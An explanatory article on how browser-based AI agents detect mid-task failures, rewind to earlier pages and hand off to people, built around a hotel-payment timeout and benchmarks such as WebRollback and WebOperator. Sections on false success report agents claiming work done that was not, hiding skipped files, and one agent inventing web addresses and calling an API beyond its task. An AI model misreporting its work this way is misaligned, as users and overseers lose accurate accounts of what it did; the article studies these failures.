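# Rewinding and human handoff in web agents that fail partway through a task

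## Web agents and the half-finished task

A web agent is an AI model that completes tasks by reading web pages and clicking, typing and navigating in a browser. People use web agents to fill in forms, compare prices, update customer records and book travel. The agent uses the same buttons a person would, so its mistakes have the same consequences, such as a wrong date on a reservation or a message to the wrong colleague. These mistakes often happen partway through a task, when the agent has already changed something.

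An agent that fails partway through a task can rewind, which means returning the browser, the agent's memory or both to an earlier point. It can also try to repair damage that a rewind doesn't fix. Or it can hand the task to a person, with the information they need to continue, and perhaps take it back later. All of this is harder than pressing "undo" in a word processor, because a website keeps much of its record on a server that the agent can't access.

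### The agent's loop

An agent works in a loop. The software around the model, called the harness, gives the model the current page as a screenshot, a text outline, or both. The model picks an action, such as clicking a button or typing into a box. The harness carries out the action in the browser, then gives the model the resulting page. The loop repeats until the model marks the task as finished or reaches the step limit. The trajectory is the sequence of pages and actions in one attempt.

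*WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent for live websites and splits each turn of this loop into four stages. The harness has to parse the model's reply into the intended action, execute that action on the page, report what happened, and show the model what it needs for the next decision. Any of these stages can fail even when the model's reasoning is sound. In Han's early runs, a mismatch in image sizes put every click at three quarters of its intended coordinates, so when the model chose a checkbox, the harness clicked somewhere else. The harness also reported "no detectable change" after some successful clicks inside an embedded frame, which led the model to abandon an action that had worked.

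These faults hurt the agent's performance substantially. Han entered the agent in a competition four times with the same model, changing only the harness, and its score rose from 31 to 57 out of 100. Some of the gain may be luck, since live sites vary from run to run.

The embedded-frame fault is a small version of a general problem. What the agent learns about the state of a task, it learns from the page and from the harness's reports about the page. The page is only the part of a website that reaches the browser. The orders, accounts and bookings live on a server, and the agent can't look at them directly. It can only load another page and read whatever the site chooses to display. (A person at a keyboard has the same limitation, though a person usually has a phone with a banking app on it too.)

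### Temporary and persistent state

"State" here means the condition of things at a given moment. Temporary state, such as the scroll position, an open menu or text in an unsubmitted form, exists only in the open page. Persistent state outlasts the page and includes records on the website's server, cookies (small pieces of data that a site stores in the browser) and stored logins. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) formally defines this division.

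A web agent might fail while filling in a four-page job application. If the browser crashes while the agent is typing on page one, the text is lost and nothing else changes. But many sites save each page to the server when the user presses "Next". If the agent fails on page three, a draft application already exists in the user's name, and closing the tab doesn't delete it.

A web page doesn't always show which kind of state an action will change. A button marked "Apply" might filter a list of jobs or send an application for one of them.

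Researchers who test agents also run into persistent state. Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *WebArena-Pro* that in several older tests, the changes an agent makes during one task stay on the test site and can contaminate later tasks. Their own test restores every site to its starting condition before each task, which they can do because they run the sites themselves.

### A payment page that times out

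Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel room for two nights. The agent finds a room, fills in the guest's name and card details, and presses "Pay". The page hangs for a minute, and then the browser shows a timeout error.

A timeout only means that no answer came back in time. On a typical site, pressing "Pay" sends a request to the hotel's server. The server asks a payment company to charge the card, writes the booking into a database, and sends back a confirmation page. Something can go wrong at any point in this chain, so at the moment of the error one of these is true:

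- The hotel has not charged the card, because the request never arrived or the payment failed.
- The hotel has charged the card but has no booking, because the server failed between the two steps.
- The hotel has charged the card and booked the room, and only the confirmation page went missing.

The agent gets the same error page in every case. The server may also still be working on the request, so the outcome could change while the agent decides what to do.

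The agent has five possible responses. It can retry, by pressing "Pay" again. It can rewind to an earlier page, such as the list of rooms. It can compensate, which means taking a new action to offset the old one, like cancelling the booking or requesting a refund. It can ask the user. Or it can stop and report what happened. How well each of these turns out depends on facts the agent doesn't have:

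| Response | No charge | Charge but no booking | Charge and booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | Books the room, if the fault has passed | May charge the card twice | May charge twice and book two rooms |
| Rewind | Costs a little time | Leaves the charge in place | Leaves the charge and the booking in place |
| Compensate | Finds nothing to cancel | Recovers the money, if the hotel agrees | Cancels a room the user wanted, maybe for a fee |
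| Ask | Interrupts the user over a small problem | Lets the user look for the charge | Lets the user look for a confirmation email |
| Stop | Leaves the user without a room | Leaves the user out of pocket | Leaves the user with a room they may not know about |

Rewinding seems cautious and does no harm by itself, but an agent that then continues the task is retrying the payment. The browser returns to a page that looks exactly as it did before the payment, so the agent will fill in the form and press "Pay" again.

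It would obviously help to find out what happened before choosing. The agent could open the hotel's "My bookings" page. If the room is there, the matter is mostly settled. If the page is empty, though, the hotel may or may not have taken the money, and the way to find out is to check the card account, which the user can usually see and the agent usually can't. This is a pretty good reason to involve a person, even when the agent is very capable. (Asking at this point is different from a confirmation, in which the agent pauses for the user's approval before it presses "Pay".)

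The record of the attempt also matters. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how prepared online shops are for purchases by agents, starts from a similar case, in which an agent with a fixed budget reaches a resort's rate page that lists a nightly price with no mention of tax. Card-network rules now cover purchases by agents, and a dispute over such a purchase can depend on what the agent was shown and what it accepted. If the agent's harness saved the page as it appeared just before the payment, the user at least has that record to send to the hotel.

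There is evidence that web agents both retry too much and stop too soon. In *ClawBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 153 everyday tasks on 144 live sites, including purchases, reservations and applications. With the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, successful attempts took a median of 64 browser operations and failed ones took 120. The researchers attributed many of the failures to unproductive loops, in which the agent kept trying to get past an anti-bot check or to reach the final submission. Six of the eight models also often failed at the last step, where the agent reached the confirmation page but never pressed the button. When an agent stops there, the booking isn't made, but it is clear that the user hasn't been charged.

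### What recovery is worth

Rewinding and human handoff are worth the effort because small error rates compound over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that it gets all the steps of a twenty-step task right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so it fails about one task in three.

If the agent catches and repairs 80% of its failed steps, a step ruins the task only when both the step and its repair fail, which has a probability of 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004. The chance of finishing the twenty-step task becomes 0.996²⁰, or about 92%. To get the same result without recovery, developers would need a model that makes one fifth as many mistakes. The difference is larger at fifty steps, where the agent succeeds about 36% of the time without recovery and about 82% of the time with it.

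Real steps are not independent, however, because later steps use the results of earlier ones. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), an analysis of how agents fail on long tasks, adds that the options for recovery shrink as a task goes on. In the hotel example, correcting a wrong date takes a click or two on the search page but may require a cancellation fee after payment.

The model rereads its own history at every step, and a history full of errors seems to make further errors more likely, an effect that *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. In one case, the agent got stuck rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The researchers reviewed annotated failures by hand and judged that roughly 33% of those on WebShop, a simulated online shop, fit this pattern, compared with 48% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and 20% on GAIA,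 a set of questions for AI assistants. They caution that these percentages are rough because it is subjective which steps count as wrong in such tasks.

Self-conditioning affects recovery in particular. In the simple calculation, an unrepaired error has already ruined the task, so later steps don't matter. A repaired error lets the task continue with the mistake still in the agent's history. As an invented example, if the error rate for the remaining steps rose from 2% to 10% after the first repaired failure, the chance of finishing the twenty-step task would fall from 92% to about 89%. If the agent also caught only half of those later failures, the chance would fall to about 83%. That is still far better than the 67% without recovery, so the case for recovery holds, but 92% is probably optimistic.

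The calculation also assumes that repairs use no resources and cause no new problems. If an agent responds to the hotel timeout by paying again, the formula doesn't count the second payment as a problem.

### How capable agents are, and where researchers test them

Agents got much better at operating computers during 2026. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists filling out online forms among the model's uses and reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of general computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 89.3% for that newer model on a later version, OSWorld 2.1. Both scores give partial credit for incomplete work and come from the offline part of the test. They show that agents have become good at using software, but not how often an agent will finish a booking on a real website. Most people don't work this way yet, as Forlini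 (2026) noted in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*.

Researchers have two main options for websites. They can run their own copies or imitations, or they can send agents to the live web.

WebArena, a widely used test with 812 tasks, is self-hosted, and so is its November 2026 successor, WebArena-Pro, by Kerboua and colleagues. WebArena-Pro sets 300 tasks on 20 applications that imitate services such as Slack, Gmail and Airbnb. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 tied for the best result, at 62.3%. On the travel tasks, which are the closest to the hotel example, the best result was 57.7%. Because the researchers control the servers, their grading software can query a site directly to check whether a booking exists, which the agent in the hotel example cannot do.

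*EverydayBench* (2026) reports that the strongest of 23 agent set-ups passed 54.55% of 77 tasks on live sites. The best result in ClawBench was lower, at 33.3%, but ClawBench tested older models in April, and its tasks involve a lot more form-filling and submitting. Both benchmarks differ from WebArena-Pro in tasks, models and grading, so subtracting either score from the WebArena-Pro score would not isolate the effect of realism.

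Tests on live sites can't be repeated exactly because the sites change between runs. *TimeWarp* (2026) points out that the underlying data can change too, which makes the answer key unreliable, and that anti-bot measures such as CAPTCHAs interfere with automated testing. Tests on copies avoid these problems but omit parts of real sites. The websites in *WebForge* (2026), for example, are generated pages with no server behind them, so a payment can't stall halfway through server processing.

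Neither approach captures the hotel timeout very well. ClawBench runs on real sites but blocks the final request before it reaches the server, so that tests don't make real purchases or submit real job applications. The payment therefore never goes through, and the agent never has to deal with a charge it can't see. On a self-hosted copy, the payment can go through and researchers can even stage a timeout, but they can also restore the whole server afterwards. A rewind method that relies on restoring the server may work well on a copy and have no equivalent on the hotel's real website, where only the hotel can change the database.

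## Noticing that a task has gone wrong

An agent can't choose between retrying, rewinding and asking for help until it detects a problem. The hotel timeout is easy to detect because the browser displays an error. If the agent had picked the wrong night instead, every page would have loaded normally and the booking would have gone through.

Developers can use six main signals of failure: an explicit error, an unchanged page, repeated actions, a mismatch between the page the agent expected and the one it got, low confidence, and a critic's verdict. A critic is a model or rule that checks, after an action, whether the task is still going as intended.

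### What each signal catches and misses

Explicit errors, such as a "page not found" notice or a red message under a form field, are the easiest to detect, and they often include instructions for fixing the problem. One ClawBench task involved about 40 screens of forms on an insurance site. The site rejected a Canadian postcode, so the model Qwen 3.5 switched to a US one and eventually submitted the form, according to a Chinese news report on the benchmark, 机器之心's *33%！Claude、GPT、Gemini 在真实网站上集体翻车，ClawBench 把 AI agent 打回原形* (2026). But a site only reports errors its designers anticipated, so a valid but wrong date produces no message. An error message can also follow an action that worked, as the hotel timeout might.

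The harness can compare the page before and after an action. An unchanged page suggests that a click missed its target or a button did nothing. The comparison gives a false alarm when it leaves out the part of the page that changed, as in the embedded-frame fault that Han found, or when the site saves something on its server without showing it. It misses a failure when something irrelevant changes, such as a rotating advert.

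Repeated actions suggest a loop, like the ones in ClawBench. A simple counter would catch an agent that keeps refreshing a CAPTCHA page but miss one that rewords the same useless search each time. It would also wrongly flag the agent on the insurance site, which needed to move to the next screen dozens of times. A better rule also checks for progress. *Speculative Rollback Correction for Quality-Diverse Web Agent Imitation* (2026), a study of SRC, a method for training web agents, instructs its critic to treat repeated clicks on one control as a loop unless the screenshots show that the first click failed.

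An agent can also write down what it expects before it acts, such as "this will open the rooms for 12 May", and compare that with the page it gets. This catches wrong pages, wrong items and unexpected login screens. It works only if the prediction is specific, since "a payment page will appear" is also true of the payment page for the wrong room. If the model misreads the date on both pages, the prediction will match the observation and the check will miss the error.

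Misreading now accounts for much of what goes wrong, at least in office software. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) tested agents on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The best scored 98%, and five models lost no points at all to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Reading errors caused between 48% and 100% of the lost points for each of the seven models that the company audited. Error messages, unchanged pages and repetition mostly reveal actions that failed, so they would probably miss most of these mistakes. (Unfamiliar sites with anti-bot checks presumably still cause plenty of failed actions.)

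A harness can measure confidence by asking the model for a score, reading the probabilities it assigned to its output, or running the same decision several times and checking whether the answers agree. Low confidence is a useful signal when a page is ambiguous, for example when two hotels have the same name, but it doesn't catch confident mistakes. For four of the models that Artificial Analysis tested, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong on every attempt. Running those models again would have produced another wrong answer, perhaps the same one.

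A critic can catch a sensible-looking step towards the wrong goal, which the other signals usually miss. WebRollback, a method for returning the browser to an earlier page, relies on a critic. A critic that is itself a model needs at least one extra call each time, and it may accept the agent's account of its own work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that judge models took a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished. On AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps that agents operate by writing code, the judges also favoured longer and more complex sequences of actions. To guard against this, SRC's instructions warn the critic that the agent's stated reasoning may be wrong and tell it to judge mainly from the screenshots and the actions.

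### Checks before and after each action

Michelson, Bibal and Minton (2026), in *Agents on a LEASH*, describe a framework that builds checks into every step. (An escalation system with the same name is unrelated.) LEASH divides a job into very small tasks, and each small task has three parts:

1. The agent checks that the action is possible, for example that the page has a "Username" box.
2. The agent acts, by typing the username.
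3. The agent checks the result, by reading the box back and comparing it with the intended username.

If the agent typed the username into the password box, the username box is still empty, so the last check fails. When a check fails, the agent stops and waits for its next scheduled run.

Michelson and colleagues have used LEASH since October 2025 to screen papers submitted to the *Journal of AI Research*. The agent logs in to the journal's live site and checks that each submission is a PDF in the right format, that the author list matches, and that the authors answered three required questions. It writes its judgement in a spreadsheet, and a person confirms it. In about two weeks the agent made 91 decisions, and human reviewers judged 82 (90%) correct. That figure excludes runs that stopped before the agent reached a decision.

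The agent's mistakes were mostly in reading and judgement. It misread PDFs that opened with an explanation of revisions, and it failed some authors because it found their answers inadequate, when it only had to check that the answers existed. Checks on each action can't catch these mistakes, because the agent had opened the right page and found the right text.

The researchers also compared LEASH with Comet, a commercial browser agent from Perplexity. They were reluctant to give Comet a privileged login to the real journal, so they ran both agents on a local copy with five sample papers, three times each. LEASH assessed every paper correctly in every run. Comet did so in one run, scored 60% in another, and never finished the remaining one. In the unfinished run, Comet got sidetracked while trying to open a PDF. It made up six web addresses and visited them, and tried to call an API, an interface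 meant for software. All six addresses led to "not found" errors, but a correct guess could have rejected or deleted a paper.

This is weak evidence that the checks made the difference. The comparison covers three runs of one task. The developers had written LEASH's steps for that task, while Comet got a single prompt. Michelson and colleagues call the comparison illustrative. A better test would keep LEASH's small steps and remove only the checks.

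A check can also pass when the task has failed, depending on what it looks for. The journal agent confirms a login by checking that the "Login" button is gone. A similar check for the "Pay" button would pass after the hotel timeout, because the error page doesn't have that button either. It would be safer to look for something that only a successful payment produces, such as a booking number.

### How often to check

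Using a model to check before and after each action roughly triples the number of model calls. The alternative is to review several actions at once.

The SRC study compared different intervals. In SRC, a weaker "student" model takes a few actions, and a stronger "teacher" model reviews them. The teacher either accepts them all or identifies the earliest harmful one. If there is a harmful action, the software resets the site and replays the actions before it, and the teacher supplies a replacement. The study tested this on imitations of Gmail, GitLab and the project-management tool Linear from WebArena-Infinity, a set of generated websites with automatic grading.

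| Actions per review | Tasks completed | Reviews | Corrections | Total teacher calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.6% | 2,603 | 721 | 3,324 |
| 3 | 51.9% | 1,744 | 785 | 2,529 |
| 5 | 50.6% | 1,708 | 881 | 2,589 |
| 7 | 50.6% | 1,227 | 604 | 1,831 |

Reviewing every action used the most calls and led to the fewest completed tasks. One likely reason is that a single action often doesn't show whether the agent is making progress. Opening a menu can look pointless until the next click, and the SRC researchers acknowledge that some subtasks take several actions before anyone can assess progress.

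The researchers chose three actions as the best interval, but the evidence for preferring three to seven is weak. The results for the two intervals differ by only four tasks out of 320, which could easily be chance, and the three-action interval used 38% more calls.

Longer intervals between reviews reduce the number of calls to the teacher but may not save money, because each call includes more screenshots. The teacher receives one screenshot for each action under review plus a final one, so reviewing after every action required about 5,200 screenshots, while reviewing after every seven required up to 9,800.

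These results come from collecting training data on sites that the researchers could reset. When the student declared a task finished, the teacher also got the automatic grader's verdict, which an agent on a real hotel site wouldn't have. Reviewing at fixed intervals is also risky on real sites, because an agent that reviews its work after every third action may already have clicked "Pay" on the second.

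It therefore makes sense to check before any action that might change persistent state, and less often elsewhere. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of actions go wrong and a check catches 80% of those, so 1.6% of checks catch a mistake. If the mistake is opening the wrong menu, which wastes five further actions, the average check saves 0.016 × 5 = 0.08 actions but uses a whole model call. If the mistake is paying $200 for the wrong night, the average check saves 0.016 × $200 = $3.20. Artificial Analysis measured costs of $0.17 for an entire attempt at an office task with GPT-6.1 Terra and $2.90 with Claude Opus 5.5, so one check before "Pay" would cost much less than it saves on average.

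False alarms are another reason to be selective. If the check in this example also flags 5% of good actions, it will flag 16 real mistakes and 49 good actions out of 1,000. Three out of four alarms would be false, and each could lead the agent to undo good work. SRC's teacher has instructions to accept the student's actions when it is unsure, unless the student claims that the task is complete.

### Agents that report success anyway

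The exception is sensible, because agents often report success on tasks they haven't completed. Artificial Analysis examined 400 finished attempts that had lost points. In 349 of them (87%), the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. Among agent designs that explicitly signal completion, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* attributes 75.8% of failures on AppWorld to false success. False success was more common on easier tasks, where agents declared success after little exploration.

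Agents also declare tasks complete too early on live sites. In ClawBench, GPT-5.4 was asked to order a Big Mac and 20 Chicken McNuggets on DoorDash. It found the restaurant, added a Big Mac to the cart, declared that both items were correct, and stopped without placing the order. GPT-5.4 is an older model, but Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that early testers of those models also complained about premature completion. OpenAI responded that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements to the models.

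The most detailed measurements come from coding tools. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents. In two thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four fifths of those it didn't tell the user. When agents didn't disclose the gap, they missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where they covered every file.

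*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it analysed overstated success. In one case, an agent passed its tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong place, and reported "Done." A web agent could make a similar mistake by saving a job application as a draft and telling the user it had been submitted.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which classifies failures that users reported, counted 679 reports of agents misdescribing their own actions, or 10.3% of the total. People mostly post about agents when something has gone wrong, so the 10.3% isn't an estimate of how often agents do this.

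Training may be partly to blame. If a grader can't tell finished work from a convincing report of it, training rewards both. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) adds that a grader might even score a report that claims full coverage above one that admits a gap. The paper didn't test this explanation, but it notes that OpenAI attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

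A report can also mislead by leaving something out. If a hotel's cancellation terms fail to load, an agent might book the room anyway and report only the booking, so the user wouldn't know that the agent never read the terms. Developers could instruct an agent to list every obstacle it met, which would be cheaper than retraining the model if it worked.

Some agents have the opposite problem and don't notice that they have succeeded. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) studied embodied agents, which move around and handle objects. One model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached its goal in 399 episodes but didn't report completion in 201 of them, and mostly kept moving around. A web agent that kept acting after booking a room might book another one.

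A widely reported study by Decodo, a web-data company, examined vendors' claims about browsing agents rather than whether the agents notice that a task has gone wrong. The headline of TechRadar's *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* continues "despite claiming they can", which refers to the vendors' claims. *AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test* (Lagonsin, 2026) explains the study's design. Decodo gave 45 tools up to two points for each of ten functions, based on how clearly the vendor documented the function. Its researchers then tested selected claims in real workflows and recorded crashes, timeouts and unfinished tasks.

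Claude for Chrome and Amazon Nova Act had the highest total score, 18 out of 20. Transactions had the lowest average of any function, 0.43 out of 2, and only six tools got full marks for them. Since the scores depend on documentation, a low score could mean that a tool fails at purchases or that its vendor wrote little about them. The scores don't show how often an agent falsely tells a user that a purchase went through.

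### Was the timeout before or after the payment?

In the hotel example, the page might time out while the card form is still loading, before the agent presses "Pay". The harness's record of actions is enough to identify this case, because there should be no payment without a click on "Pay". But the record has to be right about where each click landed, which it wasn't in Han's early runs.

After the agent presses "Pay" and gets an error page, most of the signals are the same whether or not the hotel charged the card. The error message is identical, and in both cases the page has changed but doesn't match the agent's prediction. The agent hasn't repeated any actions yet. The model's confidence depends on what is on the screen, and a critic works from the same screenshots.

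The browser's network log gives limited evidence of whether the payment went through. If the browser failed to connect to the hotel's server, the payment request almost certainly never arrived. A "504 Gateway Timeout" means that an intermediate server received the request but got no answer in time from the system behind it, which may still have charged the card. If the browser stopped waiting for a response, the request may have arrived and may still be in progress.

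Checking the user's bookings before paying makes it easier for the agent to tell afterwards whether a new booking went through. If "My bookings" is empty just before the agent presses "Pay", a booking that appears after the timeout is almost certainly the new one. Without the earlier check, the agent might mistake an old reservation for it. The agent should also look again after a few minutes, in case the server was slow. If the agent has access to the user's inbox, a confirmation email would also show that the booking went through.

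If no booking or email appears, the agent still doesn't know whether the hotel charged the card, and its report should make this clear. "I couldn't complete the booking" would be a bad report, because the user would probably book the room again.

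## Returning the browser to an earlier page

Suppose the agent in the hotel example notices, before it pays, that it has picked 12 June instead of 12 May. It needs to return to the page where it chose the date. It can press the back button a few times, as a person would, but there are stronger methods, which differ in how much of the earlier page they restore.

All of these methods act on the browser. They can restore some temporary state, but they don't undo changes to persistent state, such as a draft booking that the site has already saved.

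### Four ways to go back

The weakest method is the back button, which many agents have as a "go back" action. It loads the previous address in the tab's history, so it works well when the agent has just followed a wrong link. But it moves one step at a time, and agents often notice a mistake late. *BEAP-Agent* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an agent that backtracks through desktop software, found that the step just before the agent recognises an error is often not the one that caused it. The back button can also go back too far, because on many sites opening a menu or applying a filter doesn't change the address, and "back" then skips the page the agent needed.

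The harness can instead save the address of every page and load any of them directly, which takes the agent back several steps at once. *See and Remember* (2026) keeps the saved addresses in a stack. When the agent follows a link, the harness adds the address of the page the agent left. If the new page is a "not found" error or obviously irrelevant, the harness removes the most recent address from the stack and returns to that page. This quick check comes before the critic's slower evaluation, so the agent spends little time on dead ends.

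Loading an address produces a fresh copy of the page, without the scroll position, open menus or unsent form text. Returning to a page this way also requires the page to have its own address. If a hotel site uses the same address for all four steps of its booking form, loading that address won't necessarily bring back step three.

A harness can rebuild more of the page by returning to the start and replaying the agent's actions in order. This can restore a half-filled form, because the harness types everything again. Replaying is slow, since getting back to the fifteenth page means repeating every action that led there. It can also fail if the site has changed in the meantime. The worst problem is that it repeats actions that changed persistent state. If the agent's fourth action added a room to a basket, the replay may add a second one. Resetting the server first would prevent this, but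 only a test copy of the site can be reset.

The most powerful of the four methods combines saved addresses with replay. The harness loads the nearest checkpoint, a page it can reliably restore from its address, and replays only the actions that came after it. If the agent had scrolled down a page of search results and opened a menu, the harness loads the results page and repeats those two actions.

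| Method | What it restores | What it loses or risks |
|---|---|---|
| Back button | The previous page in the tab's history | Often loses menus and form text, and moves one step at a time |
| Saved address | Any earlier page with its own address | Loses scroll position, open menus and unsent form text |
| Replay from the start | The earlier page and its temporary state, if the site behaves as before | Takes many actions, and may repeat changes on the server |
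| Checkpoint and replay | The same, with fewer actions | Fails if the site no longer shows the same page, and can still repeat a change made after the checkpoint |

All four methods leave cookies and logins in their current state. If the agent changed the site's currency from pounds to euros after visiting the earlier page, that page may come back with prices in euros.

Sometimes an agent only needs to reread an earlier page, for example to check a room's cancellation terms. *Web$hell* (2026), an interface between agents and websites, saves a new copy of the page each time an action changes it. The agent can read older copies at any time, though their buttons may no longer work on the live site. Reading a saved copy is safer than rewinding because the browser stays on its current page. The copy also preserves the page's content from when it was saved, which a reload might not.

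### Letting the agent choose where to return

A harness that can load any earlier page still needs to know when to do it and which page to load. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *WebRollback*, leave both decisions to the model. (This is a different team from the one behind ClawBench.) Their method adds two modules to the ordinary agent loop, a critic and a module that picks the destination:

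1. The agent looks at the current page and chooses an action. If the action is "stop", the attempt ends.
2. The browser carries out the action.
3. The critic examines the resulting page and decides whether to continue or rewind.
4. If the decision is to rewind, the second module reads a list of all the earlier states and picks one.
5. The harness loads the address it saved for that state.
6. The harness cuts the trajectory, so that the steps after the chosen state no longer appear in it.

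In the hotel example, the critic might detect on the sixth page that the rooms are for June. The second module could then pick the second page, where the agent entered the date, and the browser would go straight there. The agent would continue as though it had never taken the four steps in between. This should reduce self-conditioning, where errors in the history lead to more errors, but an agent with no record of a mistake may repeat it.

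Zhang and colleagues tested WebRollback on two benchmarks that use live websites, Mind2Web-Live and WebVoyager. They compared it with a "one-way" agent, which has only an ordinary "go back" action for returning to earlier pages, and a "best-first" agent, which scores each page it reaches and continues from the one with the highest score, even if that is an earlier page. Every agent had at most 16 steps per task, and the researchers ran each test three times. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent fully completed.

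| Model and tasks | One-way | Best-first | WebRollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mind2Web-Live | 20.9 ± 3.6 | 21.2 ± 0.4 | 24.1 ± 1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, WebVoyager | 38.1 ± 1.7 | 39.8 ± 3.2 | 44.3 ± 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, Mind2Web-Live | 24.5 ± 0.7 | 23.8 ± 1.2 | 27.4 ± 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, WebVoyager | 49.6 ± 1.6 | 48.0 ± 2.3 | 51.9 ± 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, 100 random tasks | 38.5 ± 0.5 | 32.8 ± 1.5 | 43.5 ± 1.5 |

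WebRollback has the highest average in all five rows, 2 to 6 points above the one-way agent. The two agents' error ranges overlap in two rows (Llama on Mind2Web-Live and Qwen on WebVoyager), so either of those gains could be due to chance, but the consistent lead across all five rows is more convincing than any single result.

The best-first results show that rewinding can hurt performance. In three of the five rows, the best-first agent did worse than the one that just kept going, and with GPT-4o it scored almost 6 points lower. Zhang and colleagues explain that a page on the right path often gets a low score because nothing on it yet shows that the goal is near, so the agent abandons it for a page that looks better. With GPT-4o, the best-first agent switched pages 7.0 times per task, against 3.5 for WebRollback. The best-first agent still earned slightly more partial credit than WebRollback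 on Mind2Web-Live with both larger open models, so it seems to complete parts of tasks without finishing them.

WebRollback's advantage seems to come from recovering faster from bad pages. The one-way agent had to restart or go back repeatedly to recover from a bad page in 19% of cases, compared with 7% for WebRollback. Faster recovery only helps if the agent has steps left to use. In a separate analysis of 100 tasks with fine-tuned smaller models, the three strategies performed about equally with a limit of 8 steps, and the two that rewind outperformed the third as the limit rose to 32.

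The success rates may be too high because GPT-4o graded the attempts, and judge models can mistake a confident ending for a finished task. The ranking still holds if the grader is equally lenient with all three agents. The step counts are about the same for WebRollback and the one-way agent, but they don't include the extra computation of running the critic after every action. WebRollback also restores pages by address alone, so its results provide little evidence about tasks where the agent needs to recover a half-filled form.

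### Replaying in a second tab

WebOperator, by Dihan and colleagues, uses the checkpoint method and builds on earlier work on tree search. In a search tree, each page is a point and each action is a branch leading to another page. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) describes the usual version, in which the agent tracks every point it could continue from, estimates how promising each one is, and always continues from the best. This is the best-first strategy that WebRollback was compared with.

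Koh and colleagues brought the idea to web agents in 2024, in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*. Their agent returned to an earlier page by resetting the environment and replaying every action from the start. With GPT-4o, it completed 19.2% of WebArena tasks. The method assumed that every action was reversible, which is unsafe to assume on a site that takes real bookings.

WebOperator doesn't need to try an action to score it. On each page, the model proposes up to three actions, and a scoring model estimates how far each would advance a checklist of subgoals. The unused proposals go into a queue. If the agent later decides that the best option is one it proposed on an earlier page, it has to get back to that page, which it does like this:

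1. The harness finds the nearest checkpoint. A page qualifies if it looks the same after a refresh and its address is different from that of the page before it.
2. The harness opens the checkpoint's address in a second tab, leaving the original tab alone.
3. The harness replays the remaining actions, such as scrolling or typing, and compares the page with a snapshot from the first visit as it goes.
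4. If everything matches, the harness closes the old tab and the agent continues in the new one.
5. If anything doesn't match, the harness closes the new tab, drops the proposed action and picks another.

On the hotel site, a results page whose address contains the dates would probably be a checkpoint, but not while its "sort by" menu is open, because a refresh closes the menu. An empty guest form with its own address might also be a checkpoint, but once the agent has typed a name into it, a refresh may clear the text. To restore the half-filled form, the harness would load the empty one and type the name again.

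The comparison in step 3 can't require identical pages, because adverts and other details change all the time. WebOperator mainly checks the element that the next action will use. An element with the same identifier must still exist and have the same role, label and value, and the surrounding part of the page's outline must be unchanged. A change elsewhere on the page could be missed. For example, the check might pass if the price of the room went up but the "Reserve" button and its surroundings stayed the same.

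If a replay goes wrong in the second tab, the page in the first tab is still intact. But both tabs use the same login and server, so a replayed click that reserves a room would still make the reservation. WebOperator relies on separate rules to keep actions that change persistent state out of its replays.

Dihan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may fail every time on sites that change a lot. The agent could then never rewind and would only move forward, like a one-way agent. This is a fairly safe way to fail, because the agent stays on a known page instead of acting on one it has mistaken for an earlier page.

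### What backtracking adds to WebOperator's score

WebOperator, using GPT-4o, completed 54.6% of WebArena tasks, the highest score in its comparison. Two other tree-search agents using the same model scored 35.8% and 37.2%. However, the competitors' figures come from their own papers, and the agents differ in much more than how they rewind. ScribeAgent, which doesn't use tree search, scored 53.0%. On 129 WebVoyager tasks, which use live sites, WebOperator completed 63.6% and AgentOccam, another agent without tree search, completed 48.8%.

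About 40% of the WebArena tasks that WebOperator completed involved at least one backtrack. That sounds like strong evidence for backtracking, but it only counts how often the agent went back, and the agent might have finished some of those tasks anyway. It is more informative to build the agent up one part at a time, which the researchers did on a subset of 155 tasks:

| Version of the agent | Tasks completed | Success rate |
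|---|---|---|
| One proposed action per page | 74 | 47.7% |
| Adds filters for impossible actions | 83 | 53.5% |
| Adds several varied proposals per page | 85 | 54.8% |
| Adds tree search with simple backtracking | 80 | 51.6% |
| Adds checkpoints and rules for destructive actions | 80 | 51.6% |
| Adds a better way to choose the next action | 91 | 58.7% |
| Adds replay in a second tab with snapshot checks | 93 | 60.0% |

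With simple backtracking, the agent completed five fewer tasks. Checkpoints, added together with the rules for destructive actions, did not change the total. The second tab and the snapshot checks added two tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The agent gained four tasks on the forum and store-management sites and lost two on the shopping site.

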